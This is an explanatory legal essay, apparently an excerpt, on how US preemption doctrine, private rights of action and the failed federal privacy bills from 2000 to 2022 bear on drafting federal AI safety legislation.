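# What the Failure of Federal Privacy Law Teaches About Federal AI Safety Law

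## What are preemption and the private right of action?

The United States has no comprehensive privacy law, meaning a federal statute that covers personal data across most of the economy. Congress has considered bills for one since about 2000 and has passed none. Legislators have repeatedly disagreed over whether such a law should include preemption and a private right of action. Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law, which here would mean overriding stricter state privacy laws. A private right of action is a statutory right for individuals to sue a violator themselves. Legislators now face the same two questions in federal bills on the safety of the most advanced AI systems.

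### How federal law displaces state law

The Supremacy Clause of the Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds the judges of every state to follow it, even when their own state's law conflicts with it. The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's primer *Federal Preemption* (2023) sorts the case law into express preemption, where Congress states in a statute that federal law displaces state law, and implied preemption, where courts infer the displacement.

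An express clause can be as short as the one in the federal pesticide statute, which forbids states to impose labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. Preemption can also be implied, in two ways. Field preemption applies when federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that states have no room even for rules that agree with federal law. Arizona, for example, could not make it a state crime for immigrants to break the federal rule that they carry registration papers. Conflict preemption applies when state law clashes with federal law. Sometimes nobody could obey both, as in the Supreme Court's example of a federal ban on selling avocados with more than 7% oil and a state ban on selling avocados with less than 8%. Sometimes the state law merely obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve, a looser test that Justices Thomas and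 Gorsuch want to abandon.

Congress cannot just order the states to stop legislating. The Constitution lets it regulate individuals and companies, so a preemption clause has to rest on some federal rule or right for private parties. It is less certain how substantial that rule or right must be. The Supreme Court has read the 1978 statute that deregulated the airlines as meeting the requirement, because it gives carriers a federal right to do business free of state rules on fares and routes. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) looked at earlier technologies and found that Congress has typically replaced the state laws it removed with a substantive federal rule.

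That rule can be a floor, meaning a federal minimum that states may exceed, or a ceiling, meaning a federal standard that they may not. The statute on electronic fund transfers sets a floor, since a state law does not count as inconsistent with it if the state law protects consumers better. The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, on commercial e-mail, set a ceiling for most purposes. It displaced a broad California spam law days before that law was due to take effect, and FindLaw's *Congressional Cure-All For Consumers' Clogged Inboxes* attributed the industry's support for the act to its preemption of state law. A law can also combine the two approaches. When Congress overrode state limits on car emissions in 1967, it let only California apply for a waiver, and carmakers adapted to two standards.

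### How far a trigger phrase reaches

The trigger phrase is the wording in a preemption clause that determines which state laws the clause displaces. Small differences in this wording matter a good deal. Suppose a state requires every company that runs a chatbot to delete a user's data when the user asks. Congress then passes a statute that requires AI companies to publish safety reports but contains nothing about deleting data.

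If the federal clause displaces any state law that "relates to" artificial intelligence, the deletion rule would almost certainly be preempted, and users would lose their deletion right without getting a federal one. The Supreme Court applies this phrase to state laws that have a "connection with" the federal subject or make a "reference to" it. A law makes such a reference if it acts only on that subject, as a rule for chatbots alone does. The state's good intentions would not save the rule. In 1988 the Court struck down a Georgia statute that shielded employee benefit plans from creditors, because it referred to plans under the federal benefits statute, even though Georgia may have meant to further the federal statute's purposes. Because everything is related to everything else, as Justice Scalia once complained, the phrase has limits, and state laws with only "tenuous, remote, or peripheral"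 effects survive.

"Covered by" works differently. The closest precedent is the federal railroad safety statute, which lets states regulate until the federal government issues a rule "covering the subject matter". The Supreme Court held in 1993 that a federal rule covers a subject only if it "substantially subsume[s]" that subject. In that case, which arose from a collision at a grade crossing, federal speed limits displaced the claim that the train had gone too fast, but the claim about inadequate warning devices went ahead. Under that test, a duty to publish safety reports does not cover the deletion of user data, so the invented state rule stands. If Congress had added a section on how long AI companies may keep conversations, the answer would be arguable, because a court would have to decide whether the subject is user data in general or deletion on request.

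The third phrase comes from the CAN-SPAM Act, which displaces a state law that "expressly regulates" the use of e-mail to send commercial messages (U.S. Code, 2010). *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), an analysis from the legal research group LawAI, describes this as a facial test, meaning that a court checks whether the text of the state law names and regulates the forbidden subject. The deletion rule names chatbots, so it is preempted. But the state could redraft the rule to require *any* business that holds personal data to delete it on request. The new law would not mention chatbots, but chatbot companies would have the same duty to their users as before.

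| Federal clause displaces state laws that… | Deletion rule for chatbots only | Deletion rule for all businesses |
|---|---|---|
| "relate to" artificial intelligence | Falls | Open to dispute; survives unless its effect on AI is acute |
| concern matters "covered by" the federal statute | Survives, as the statute has no rule on deletion | Survives, for the same reason |
| "expressly regulate" artificial intelligence | Falls | Survives |

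So the phrases do not form a simple scale from broad to narrow. Under "covered by," a court looks at the contents of the federal statute, while under "expressly regulates" it looks at the wording of the state one. Courts can also apply a functional test, based on what a state law does in practice. In a 2012 case about slaughterhouses, the Supreme Court treated California's ban on *selling* certain meat as a command to the slaughterhouses themselves. It is also uncertain how courts will read new phrases, such as "specifically regulating" in a 2026 AI bill. Bullock expects a broad, functional reading, while Out of Control's *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* argues that the word "model" later in the clause keeps it narrow.

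### What a savings clause saves

A savings clause lists state laws or claims that survive preemption. The one in the CAN-SPAM Act protects state laws "not specific to electronic mail", including trespass, contract and tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence). Proposals on AI often contain a similar exception for "generally applicable" laws, which do not single out one technology. It can be unclear which laws qualify. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, gives the example of Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which forbids copying an artist's voice by any technological means. That ban does not single out AI, but Tennessee plainly passed the act in 2024 because AI had made such copying easy. Nobody knows whether a court would consider it generally applicable.

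Savings clauses can also decide whether an injured person may sue. Shawn Montgomery lost a leg when a truck hit his stationary tractor-trailer in Illinois. He sued the broker that had arranged the shipment, alleging that it negligently hired a trucking company with a poor safety rating. Federal law displaces state laws "related to a price, route, or service" of truckers and brokers, but a savings clause keeps the states' authority over safety "with respect to motor vehicles". In *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC, et al* (2026), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the savings clause preserved his claim. Justice Kavanaugh, concurring, thought the case close and called such phrases "somewhat elastic". One of his reasons for siding with Montgomery was that federal law imposed no meaningful safety duties on brokers, so preemption would have left them without meaningful safety regulation.

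Six weeks later, John Durnell lost his case in the Supreme Court. He had used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years, developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, and won $1.25 million from a Missouri jury because the label carried no cancer warning. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved the label without one. In *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), seven justices held that a state-law duty to add the warning was a labeling requirement "in addition to or different from" the federal ones, so the pesticide statute barred the claim. According to Hjelmaas's summary in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, Justice Jackson argued in dissent that the federal requirement was the statute's general ban on misleading or inadequate labels, and that Missouri's duty to warn merely repeated it.

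The words at issue in *Durnell* refer to state "requirements" and don't mention lawsuits, but the Court has long counted duties under tort law as requirements. The federal boating statute instead displaced "a law or regulation", and the Court let tort suits proceed. A drafter's choice of noun can therefore settle much of the argument over private suits before anyone reaches the enforcement section.

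Even careful drafting cannot settle every question about preemption. The federal car safety statute has a savings clause for liability at common law (law that judges develop case by case), but in 2000 the Supreme Court still threw out a suit over a Honda without a driver's airbag, because regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice of restraints and the suit would have obstructed that policy. The Court has sometimes presumed that Congress does not mean to displace the states' traditional powers, but the Congressional Research Service found that it invokes this presumption inconsistently. The justices' perceived leanings are not a much more reliable guide. In April 2026 The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, described Roberts, Alito and Kavanaugh as favoring broader preemption than Thomas and Gorsuch. But in *Durnell*, Thomas voted for preemption along with Sotomayor and Kagan,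 while Gorsuch joined the dissent.

### Who enforces a statute

Congress can give the power to enforce a law to a federal agency, state attorneys general, private citizens, or some combination of them.

Pesticide labeling is an example of agency enforcement. A manufacturer that departs from a label approved by the EPA faces civil and criminal penalties. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) usually enforces consumer law, and the CAN-SPAM Act (U.S. Code, *Effect on other laws*) preserves its power to act against deceptive or unfair commercial e-mail. State attorneys general, the chief law officers of the states, can sue on behalf of residents even where a state has lost the power to write its own rules. Fu and Phillips-Robins recount that when Congress took over nutrition labeling, it let the states enforce the federal rules but not change them, which helped ease the fear that distant federal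 enforcement would leave consumers unprotected.

A private right of action comes from a statute, such as Section 1983, the federal law that lets people sue state officials for civil rights violations. Montgomery and Durnell relied on state tort law, which lets people sue without such a provision. A federal statute can therefore withhold a private right of action and still leave people able to sue under state law, or it can preempt those suits too. Courts have hesitated to infer that Congress meant to block both. In a 1984 case about a nuclear laboratory worker contaminated with plutonium, the Supreme Court found it "difficult to believe" that Congress would remove all recourse for the injured without saying so.

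The value of a private right of action depends on its terms. If a company fails to delete a chatbot user's data, the user may have suffered no loss that a court can easily measure in money. Statutory damages address this by setting a fixed sum per violation, which the plaintiff can recover without proving the size of the loss. If that sum is $1,000, few people would hire a lawyer to sue alone. In a class action, however, one or more plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. If the company ignored deletion requests from 200,000 users, the claim would be $200 million.

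Other terms weaken enforcement. A cure period gives a company time, often 30 or 60 days, to correct a violation before anyone can penalize it. This works better for a broken deletion form than for a leak, which cannot be undone. Forced arbitration is a contract term, usually in the terms of service, that sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Such terms commonly rule out class actions as well. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 makes most of them enforceable, and in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) the Supreme Court held that the Act preempts a California rule against class-action waivers. Unless Congress exempts the new claims from arbitration, a company can use its own contracts to greatly weaken a private right of action.

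### Where a bill can die

A bill goes first to a committee of the House or the Senate. The chair decides whether members will debate and amend it, and most bills get no further. When Bullock analyzed an AI bill in July 2026, it was still a discussion draft and had not reached a committee. Neither of its sponsors appeared to have the backing of their party's leaders.

That backing matters because the Speaker and the majority leader control what reaches the House floor. A majority of the House, 218 members, can force a vote by signing a discharge petition, but this requires some members of the majority party to defy their leaders. In the Senate, opponents can prolong debate until 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. Neither party has held 60 seats since early 2010, so a privacy or AI bill ordinarily needs votes from both.

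Budget bills can avoid the Senate's 60-vote threshold through reconciliation, a procedure that requires only a simple majority but allows only provisions that affect the budget. Supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws tried this in 2025. The House passed the measure, and the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, approved its inclusion, but the Senate rejected it 99 to 1, according to The CyberWire's *Policy Deep Dive*.

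Both houses must pass the same text before it goes to the president, who can sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Each Congress lasts two years, and any bill that has not become law by the end has to start again from introduction.

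## Why did narrow privacy laws pass while general ones failed before 2022?

Between 1970 and 2003, Congress enacted more than a dozen privacy laws, each covering one kind of record or business, such as credit files, video rentals or commercial e-mail. Lawyers call these sectoral laws. Privacy bills covering companies in general have always failed.

The split goes back to 1974, when Senator Sam Ervin introduced a bill covering federal agencies, state and local governments, and any other organization that kept personal information. *Preemption and Privacy* (Schwartz, 2009) recounts how Congress soon cut it down to the Privacy Act, which binds only federal agencies. Legislators doubted that companies other than credit bureaus were doing much harm, and some thought it impossible to write one rule for every organization. Schwartz's account of that decision mentions neither preemption nor private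 lawsuits.

### Six laws that passed

| Law | What prompted it | Stricter state laws | Who could sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Credit Reporting Act (1970) | Secret and inaccurate credit files | Mostly a floor at first; since 1996, a ceiling on listed topics | Consumers and regulators, but only regulators for some duties |
| Video Privacy Protection Act (1988) | An article about a judge's video rentals | Floor | Customers |
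| Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, or HIPAA (1996) | The move to electronic insurance claims | Floor | The federal health department; state attorneys general since 2009 |
| Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, or COPPA (1998) | FTC surveys of children's websites | Ceiling, but only against "inconsistent" state rules | The FTC and state attorneys general |
| Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (1999) | Mergers of banks, insurers and securities firms | Floor | Federal regulators and state insurance authorities |
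| CAN-SPAM Act (2003) | Spam, and state laws against it | Ceiling, except for laws on deception | The FTC and other agencies, state attorneys general and internet providers |

Congress had no standard answer on whether to limit state laws or let consumers sue, and it has passed every combination at least once. The video, medical and financial laws leave stricter state laws in place. Customers can sue under the video act, but only public authorities can enforce the medical and financial laws. The children's and spam laws limit the states and give consumers no right to sue. The credit act now limits the states on some topics and lets consumers sue.

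The video act was easy to pass. In 1987, while the Senate was considering Judge Robert Bork for the Supreme Court, a Washington weekly published an article on the videos he had rented. Senators on both sides of the bitter fight over Bork were outraged, and the resulting act lets a customer recover at least $2,500 for an unlawful disclosure. Preemption barely came up. According to Schwartz, most video stores in 1988 were single shops with local customers, so they had little reason to worry about other states' laws. Erol's, then the country's largest video retailer, testified for the bill without mentioning preemption.

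Credit bureaus, by contrast, worked across state lines. Peter Swire, who worked on privacy in the Clinton administration, explains in IAPP's *US federal privacy preemption part 1* that the 1970 act had only a narrow preemption clause, meant to protect the bureaus from defamation suits in state courts. After a set of credit-reporting mistakes in 1991, Vermont passed a law in 1992, and Congress followed in 1996. The federal package set time limits for the bureaus to investigate consumers' complaints, required the companies that supply the bureaus with data to keep it accurate, and barred the states from regulating certain listed topics. That bar was due to expire on January 1, 2004, when states would again be able to pass stricter laws.

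As the date approached, the industry had to return to Congress while identity theft was spreading and public interest was high. President Bush signed the Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act on December 4, 2003, four weeks before the deadline. It made the existing preemption permanent and added more. Consumers got free annual credit reports, which seven states had already required in some form, and fraud alerts they could place with all the national bureaus by contacting one. The act also overrode part of a new California law that let customers stop financial companies from sharing data with their affiliates. Schwartz credits the sunset with forcing the industry to bargain, and he recommends a ten-year sunset for any preemption clause in a privacy law. Congress gave up that source of pressure when it made the preemption permanent.

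HIPAA gave Congress three years to pass a medical privacy law and required the Department of Health and Human Services to write the rules if Congress failed to. The act was mainly about health insurance, but it also pushed insurers and hospitals toward standard electronic claims, which made patients' records easier to share. Congress missed the deadline in August 1999, and the department issued its rules in December 2000, so the deadlock in Congress still led to a national standard. The act let stricter state laws stand. The Clinton administration supported this approach for both medical and financial privacy because, according to Swire, it thought states should be able to give their citizens stronger rights.

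Congress passed the children's privacy law, COPPA, within months. In June 1998 the FTC reported that most websites aimed at children collected personal information, and it asked Congress to act. By October the law had passed as part of a large spending bill. Its main rule, according to *Internet Privacy* (Smith, 2002), a report for members of Congress, is that sites must get verifiable consent from a parent before collecting data from a child under 13. As Swire understands it, the law's preemption of state law came out of extensive negotiations and helped win broad support. The extent of that preemption is less clear than the word "ceiling" suggests. In 2014 the FTC told a court that nothing in COPPA showed an intent to displace all state protections for teenagers.

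Gramm-Leach-Bliley's privacy rules were one part of a much larger bill that let banks, insurers and securities firms combine. Customers get a privacy notice and can opt out of some sharing with outside companies. States may set stricter rules, and North Dakota's voters did so by referendum in 2002.

The federal spam law had the most direct effect on a state. Washington had passed an anti-spam law in 1998, and its supreme court upheld it in 2001. In September 2003 California passed a stricter law, due to take effect on January 1, 2004, that would have banned commercial e-mail to people who had not agreed to receive it and let recipients sue for $1,000 per message. On December 16, 2003, President Bush signed the CAN-SPAM Act, under which companies may send commercial e-mail until the recipient objects, and recipients themselves cannot sue. The act overrode California's consent rule and right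 to sue, so neither took effect, but it left in place state bans on false or deceptive e-mail.

Why Congress chose a floor in one case and a ceiling in another is debatable. *Preemption in US Federal Privacy Laws*, a survey of twelve statutes by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, suggests several practical factors, including whether a company can tell which state a person lives in. A home telephone number revealed this in 1991, when Congress left states a good deal of freedom over telemarketing, but an e-mail address does not. That explanation works for spam, but Congress gave banks a floor and credit bureaus a partial ceiling even though both hold home addresses. Swire attributes the growth of preemption since the 1990s to "practical politics", in which industry insists on preemption in return for accepting new federal rules. His account fits the dates better, although the floors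 of 1996 and 1999 show that industry did not always get its way.

### The general bills, 2000 to 2021

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) started the push for a general law. In 1999 it had recommended that Congress give self-regulation more time, and early the next year it checked the results. Its report *Privacy Online* (2000) states that 97% of a random sample of commercial websites collected personal information. Only 20% of those sites even partly followed four basic principles: telling people what a site collects, offering a choice about its use, letting people see their data, and keeping the data secure. The commission voted 3 to 2 to ask Congress to make these principles binding on consumer websites and to let an agency write the details.

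Seventeen months later the FTC had a new chairman, Timothy Muris, who did not want the law. In *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference*, Muris (2001) accepted that a federal statute could build consumer confidence and bring consistency across the 50 states, but he thought it was too soon to know how to write a workable one. He cited Gramm-Leach-Bliley as a warning: "Acres of trees died to produce a blizzard of barely comprehensible privacy notices." He proposed to spend 50% more on privacy and to create a national do-not-call list for telemarketing. So the first request for a general law lost the FTC's support for reasons unrelated to preemption or lawsuits.

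Ernest Hollings, the South Carolina Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced a bill anyway in April 2002. The U.S. Senate's *Online Personal Privacy Act* (2002) would have required companies to get consent before collecting sensitive data online, such as health or financial information, and to let users opt out for other data. It would have overridden state internet privacy rules on the collection, use or disclosure of personal data obtained online, and let individuals sue. The first version allowed up to $5,000 for each misuse of sensitive data if the person could prove harm, according to CRN's *Internet Businesses Object To Senate Bill To Protect Privacy Of Online Consumers*. The committee cut this to the person's actual loss or up to $500, whichever was greater, for wrongly disclosed sensitive data, and only where state law allowed such a suit. A company could defend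 itself by showing that it had reasonable procedures in place, but courts could still triple the award for deliberate violations.

The day before the committee was due to consider the bill, CCIA (2002), a trade association for the computer and communications industry, objected to the right to sue, citing "sweeping new liability for class action lawsuits". UPI (2002) reported that the committee still approved the bill by 15 to 9, with two Republicans in favor.

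A rival House bill also preempted state law but barred private suits. Industry witnesses largely supported it at a hearing that September, and eWeek's *Privacy Bill Teed Up for Next Year* identified the sticking point as how far to shield companies from lawsuits. The two bills differed much less on preemption, probably because there was so little state law to preempt. The Hollings bill included a finding that "State governments have been reluctant to enter the field of Internet privacy regulation".

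Neither bill reached a floor vote. Gaudin (2002), in *Online Privacy Bill Stalls In Senate*, blamed the timing, since the Senate had 13 spending bills, an upcoming election and homeland security to debate. Republicans won the Senate that November, and Hollings lost his chairmanship. Even if the Senate had found time for his bill, it would have had to settle the dispute with the House over lawsuits.

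Within a few years large companies were asking for a general law. Microsoft called for one in 2005, and Google, eBay, Intel, Procter & Gamble and others joined the campaign. They wanted a law that preempted state laws and included no private right of action. Meg Whitman, then eBay's head, told a House subcommittee in 2006 that private suits would be "counterproductive" and that a law without preemption could make matters worse. Schwartz thought these companies would probably prefer no federal law to one that deferred to stricter state laws. In 2007 the retailer TJX disclosed a breach involving at least 45.7 million card accounts, and members of Congress introduced several bills, but the Congress of 2007 and 2008 adopted no significant data privacy law (Bellia 2009).

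In April 2011 Senators John Kerry, a Democrat, and John McCain, a Republican, introduced a bill that largely met the companies' terms. It would have preempted state law, with exceptions, and left enforcement to the FTC and state attorneys general. It would also have covered telephone companies and nonprofits that the FTC normally cannot regulate, according to an analysis by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, excerpted in PogoWasRight's *How would the Kerry-McCain Commercial Privacy Bill of Rights affect state security*. Microsoft, Intel, eBay and Hewlett-Packard backed the bill. Several consumer groups refused to support it, partly because it had no do-not-track rule to let people switch off tracking across websites. The Commerce Committee never voted on it.

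President Obama's proposals got no further. In February 2012 the White House published a "Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights" and asked Congress to enact it, but the administration took three years to draft a bill. The draft, released in February 2015, would have preempted state rules on processing personal data and given individuals no right to sue. Privacy groups found it full of loopholes, and FTC officials worried that its protections were too weak. Trade groups considered it a burden on business. Republicans controlled both houses by then, and no committee took up the bill.

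The next serious attempt came in late 2019, when Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, and Maria Cantwell, its leading Democrat, each proposed privacy legislation. Swire and Sanderson (2020), in *Federal privacy preemption and informed consideration of existing and future state laws*, saw signs of a bipartisan approach, since both proposals gave people rights over their data and limited how companies could collect, use and share it. But Wicker's draft displaced state privacy laws and left enforcement to public authorities. Cantwell's bill preserved stricter state laws, let individuals sue for $100 to $1,000 per violation per day, and barred companies from using arbitration clauses to block those suits. California had passed a general privacy law in 2018, so preemption would now take away rights already enacted in state law. The committee did not vote on either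 proposal. Wicker introduced new versions of his in 2020 and 2021 with the same positions on preemption and enforcement, and they also died in committee.

### What the narrow laws had in their favor

Only the 2019 failure clearly fits the usual story, in which Congress agrees on most of a privacy law and then deadlocks over preemption and lawsuits. In 2002 the two chambers disagreed about lawsuits but broadly agreed on preemption. The bills of 2011 and 2015 gave industry most of what it had asked for on both points and still failed. But if companies could block any bill without preemption, as Schwartz suspected, sponsors may have accepted preemption before drafting their bills, which would leave little trace of the dispute in the record.

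The breadth of the general bills also caused trouble. Internet companies complained that the Hollings bill singled them out. The committee then added a step toward similar rules for data collected offline, such as records from frequent-customer cards. According to UPI, this won over some members, while others suspected a tactic to tie up debate until the session ended. The insurers' lobbyist objected that the bill would overturn the medical and financial privacy rules before anyone knew how well they worked (Insurance Journal, 2002). Unlike the video act, the committee's text needed special provisions for banks and credit reporting to try to fit around the existing laws. It also needed ten separate arrangements for enforcement by bodies other than the FTC, including the Department of Transportation for airlines and the Department of Agriculture for meatpackers.

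Preemption is also easier to write for a single subject. The credit act preserves state laws except on listed topics. A general bill usually displaces state laws and then lists exceptions. IAPP's *US federal privacy preemption part 2* examines a draft by the chipmaker Intel that would have displaced, with exceptions, any state civil law "primarily focused on" reducing privacy risk through rules on personal data. Swire counted 13 issues raised by that draft alone. States have hundreds of privacy laws, many on local matters such as library or student records, so a drafter who forgets an exception may displace a law unintentionally.

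Several of the narrow laws also had deadlines or other pressures behind them. Lenders and credit bureaus were due to lose their federal preemption of state laws on January 1, 2004, the same day California's new law on e-mail marketing was due to take effect. Medical privacy rules were coming whether or not Congress acted. The financial privacy rules were part of a bill that banks wanted for other reasons, and the children's rules were part of a bill that funded the government. Schwartz calls it "defensive preemption," a term borrowed from two scholars of environmental law, when companies alarmed by state laws ask Washington for a single federal rule. The general bills lacked such pressure, and internet companies could carry on as before when the Hollings bill died.

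The clearest comparison is between the Hollings bill and a spam bill that the Commerce Committee approved minutes later, on May 17, 2002. The spam bill's sponsor, Senator Conrad Burns, was one of the two Republicans who had voted with Hollings. vLex's *Commerce Committee Chairman's Privacy Bill Advances To Full Senate Vote* describes his vote as part of a reported trade of support. Both bills died at the end of that Congress. Burns's bill returned in the next Congress and, helped by California, became law within 19 months of the committee vote.

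Most of the other comparisons are weaker, because all six narrow laws had passed by the end of 2003 and most of the general bills came later. Schwartz expected many more federal sectoral laws, but few followed. Congress passed a law on genetic information in 2008 and strengthened medical privacy in 2009. In 2018 it made credit freezes free, again as part of a banking bill and again with preemption. General privacy bills may therefore have failed partly because Congress was passing fewer privacy laws of any kind.

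A narrow subject was not enough either. In 2002 California became the first state to require companies to tell people when someone had stolen their data, and by early 2009 another 44 states had similar laws. Some of the differences between these laws served little purpose. Massachusetts, for example, barred companies from describing the breach in the notice, while other states required them to. By the end of 2021 all 50 states had a breach notification law but Congress had still not passed a general one, even though this looks like a good case for defensive preemption. The state laws were already in force, so companies had learned to live with them, and a weaker federal rule would have taken protection away from residents of nearly every state.

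## Why did the three latest comprehensive privacy bills stall?

Since 2022, members of Congress have made three serious attempts at a comprehensive privacy law. Democrats and Republicans wrote the first two bills together and compromised on preemption and private lawsuits. House Republicans wrote the third alone and dropped both compromises. None has reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

| Bill | Authors | State privacy laws | Private suits | Furthest stage |
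|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act (2022) | Both parties' leaders on the House committee, and the senior Republican on the Senate committee | Displaced if "covered by" the bill, with 16 categories of exceptions | For actual losses, starting after two years | House committee approval, 53 to 2 |
| American Privacy Rights Act (2024) | The House committee's Republican chair and the Senate committee's Democratic chair | Largely displaced, with exceptions | For actual losses, with some limits on forced arbitration | House subcommittee approval |
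| SECURE Data Act (2026) | House Republicans | Displaced if they "relate to" the bill's provisions | None | House subcommittee hearing |

### The 2022 bill

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act would have let companies collect and use only the data reasonably necessary to provide what a customer had asked for, or for one of 17 other permitted purposes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022). A flashlight app, for example, would have had little basis for recording its users' location. The bill would also have barred most companies from using personal data to discriminate by race, sex or other protected characteristics, and required the largest ones to assess the potential harms of their algorithms.

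The federal bill would have preempted state laws "covered by" its provisions. Five states had comprehensive privacy laws at the time, and the bill would have overridden them wherever it dealt with the same subject. It made 16 categories of exceptions, including general consumer protection laws and breach notification laws. It also preserved a few state statutes by name, such as the Illinois law on biometric data (fingerprints and face scans, for example), along with Californians' right to sue after a data breach. The Brookings commentary *Will California be the death of national privacy legislation?* called California's fears overstated because the Supreme Court reads "covering" narrowly. But it conceded that California would lose significant parts of its law, including the "Do Not Sell" button that businesses must display.

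The compromise on private suits was more complicated. It let an injured person sue in federal court for actual losses, a court order and legal costs, starting two years after the bill became law. The plaintiff first had to notify the FTC or a state attorney general. Anyone seeking a court order, or suing a small or medium-sized business, also had to give the company a chance to fix the problem. The bill made forced arbitration clauses unenforceable for people under 18, but companies could still have used them to keep most adults out of court.

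The bill also had no statutory damages, which greatly reduced what a class action could cost a company. If a company had ignored users' deletion requests, for example, those users would have had to prove their losses, and many could not have.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles privacy bills, approved the bill 53 to 2 on July 20, 2022 (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Roll Call Vote #137*, 2022). Both votes against came from California Democrats, Anna Eshoo and Nanette Barragán. IAPP's *American Data Privacy and Protection Act heads for US House floor* called it the first comprehensive privacy bill eligible for a vote by the full House or Senate. The Hollings bill had cleared a committee in 2002, but it dealt mainly with data collected online.

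Eshoo had proposed an amendment that would have let any state give its residents stronger protection than the bill did. It lost 48 to 8, and most of the eight were Californians. Billy Long, a Missouri Republican, asked "why are we even here" if the committee was going to preserve California's law. The committee's Democratic chairman, Frank Pallone, said that "no state has a law as strong" as the bill and that the amendment would undo the compromise. Jan Schakowsky, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, called the amendment a "poison pill", according to Brookings.

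Another objection to a floor was practical. Someone has to decide whether a state law protects people better than the federal one, which is difficult when both are long and differ on dozens of points. Jessica Rich, who once ran consumer protection at the FTC, had dealt with a similar test under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. She told Brookings that a floor "can be unmanageable in practice".

#### California's campaign

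California's opposition came mainly from the California Privacy Protection Agency, which voters had created in 2020, and from Californians for Consumer Privacy, the group behind the state's privacy law. One of the group's founders, Alastair Mactaggart, had paid for its ballot campaigns with a real estate fortune. The agency and the group enlisted most of the state's leading politicians. The day before the committee vote, Governor Newsom (2022) wrote to Pallone that he had "significant concerns", and California's attorney general sent Congress a letter co-signed by nine other state attorneys general. The agency's board then voted unanimously to oppose the bill. In September, Californians for Consumer Privacy wrote to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi that the bill was a "Trojan horse" that would weaken existing privacy laws (*H.R. 8152, The American Data Privacy and Protection Act*, 2022).

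Most outside experts disagreed that the bill was weaker than California's law. Three advocacy groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, compared the two on 25 points. According to Brookings, they rated the federal bill stronger on 14, roughly equivalent on nine and weaker on two. The count is imperfect evidence, because all three groups thought well of the bill and because it weighs trivial and major differences equally. Still, some of the bill's advantages were substantial. California mostly let companies decide why they collected data and gave people a way to opt out of some uses, while the federal bill limited the collection itself. The federal bill also let people sue over more than data breaches, which were the only grounds California allowed.

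The California Privacy Protection Agency's letter to Congress, *H.R. 8152, The American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022), repeated the claim that the bill was weaker, but argued more persuasively that states should be able to "improve protections in response to future threats". California's legislature can amend the state's privacy law only in ways that further the law's purpose, so the protections are meant to grow over time. The agency can also write new rules. A federal ceiling would have stopped much of this, and the 25-point comparison could not measure that loss because it covered only the two texts as they stood in 2022. Eshoo doubted, with some reason, that Congress would keep a federal law up to date. In June 2026, Congress was still negotiating an update to the 1998 children's privacy law.

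Later events support both sides. Maryland has adopted a strict limit on data collection, which suggests that states keep improving their laws. But Maryland based that limit on the failed federal bill, which would have applied it nationwide. In June 2026, 28 states still had no comprehensive privacy law.

The agency also warned that the bill "could nearly eliminate" its own ability to do its job. The committee had tried to address this by letting the agency enforce the federal law, but the Los Angeles Times' *Congress mulls data privacy bill that would void California's tougher protections* (2022) reported that it was unclear whether Congress could legally give a state agency that power.

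#### Pelosi and Cantwell

Pelosi, a Democrat from San Francisco, decided which bills reached the House floor. At the start of September 2022 she sided with California, objecting that the bill did not guarantee Californians the same essential protections as their own law. In the same statement, which ACA International (2022), a trade association, quoted at length, she praised the committee's Democrats for winning consumers the right to seek damages in court. Pallone continued to negotiate with her, and people following the talks suggested narrowing the preemption clause to leave states more room as technology changed, according to IAPP's *Pelosi opposes proposed American Data Privacy and Protection Act*. Brookings expected the bill to pass the House if Pelosi allowed a vote after the November elections, but she never did. LegiScan's *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022) shows that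 the committee filed its formal report on December 30, a few days before that Congress ended and the bill died.

Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, also opposed the bill. Brookings' *Federal privacy negotiators should accept victory gracefully* (2022) called the bill a "three corners" compromise because the Democratic and Republican leaders in the House and Roger Wicker, the senior Republican on Cantwell's committee, had agreed to it without her. Cantwell had a new version of her own 2019 bill, which included a broad ban on using people's data in ways likely to injure them.

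Her main complaint was that the House bill had "major enforcement holes". The Spokesman-Review reported that she objected to making consumers wait before they could sue. The committee later cut the wait from four years to two, but this did not change her mind. IAPP's *Cantwell holds firm American Data Privacy and Protection Act opposition* (2022) quoted her as saying that the House was taking "a long time to come to reality" about strong enforcement. Evan Greer of the activist group Fight for the Future accused her of not negotiating in good faith.

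Cantwell also said that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, had already ruled out a Senate vote. His office put it more diplomatically, telling Communications Daily (2022) that he supported a privacy bill on which all four committee leaders agreed. Cantwell was one of the four, so this effectively gave her a veto.

### The 2024 bill

Republicans won the House in November 2022, and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who had helped write the 2022 bill, replaced Pallone as chair. In April 2024 she and Senator Cantwell, who had held out against that bill, announced their draft of the American Privacy Rights Act.

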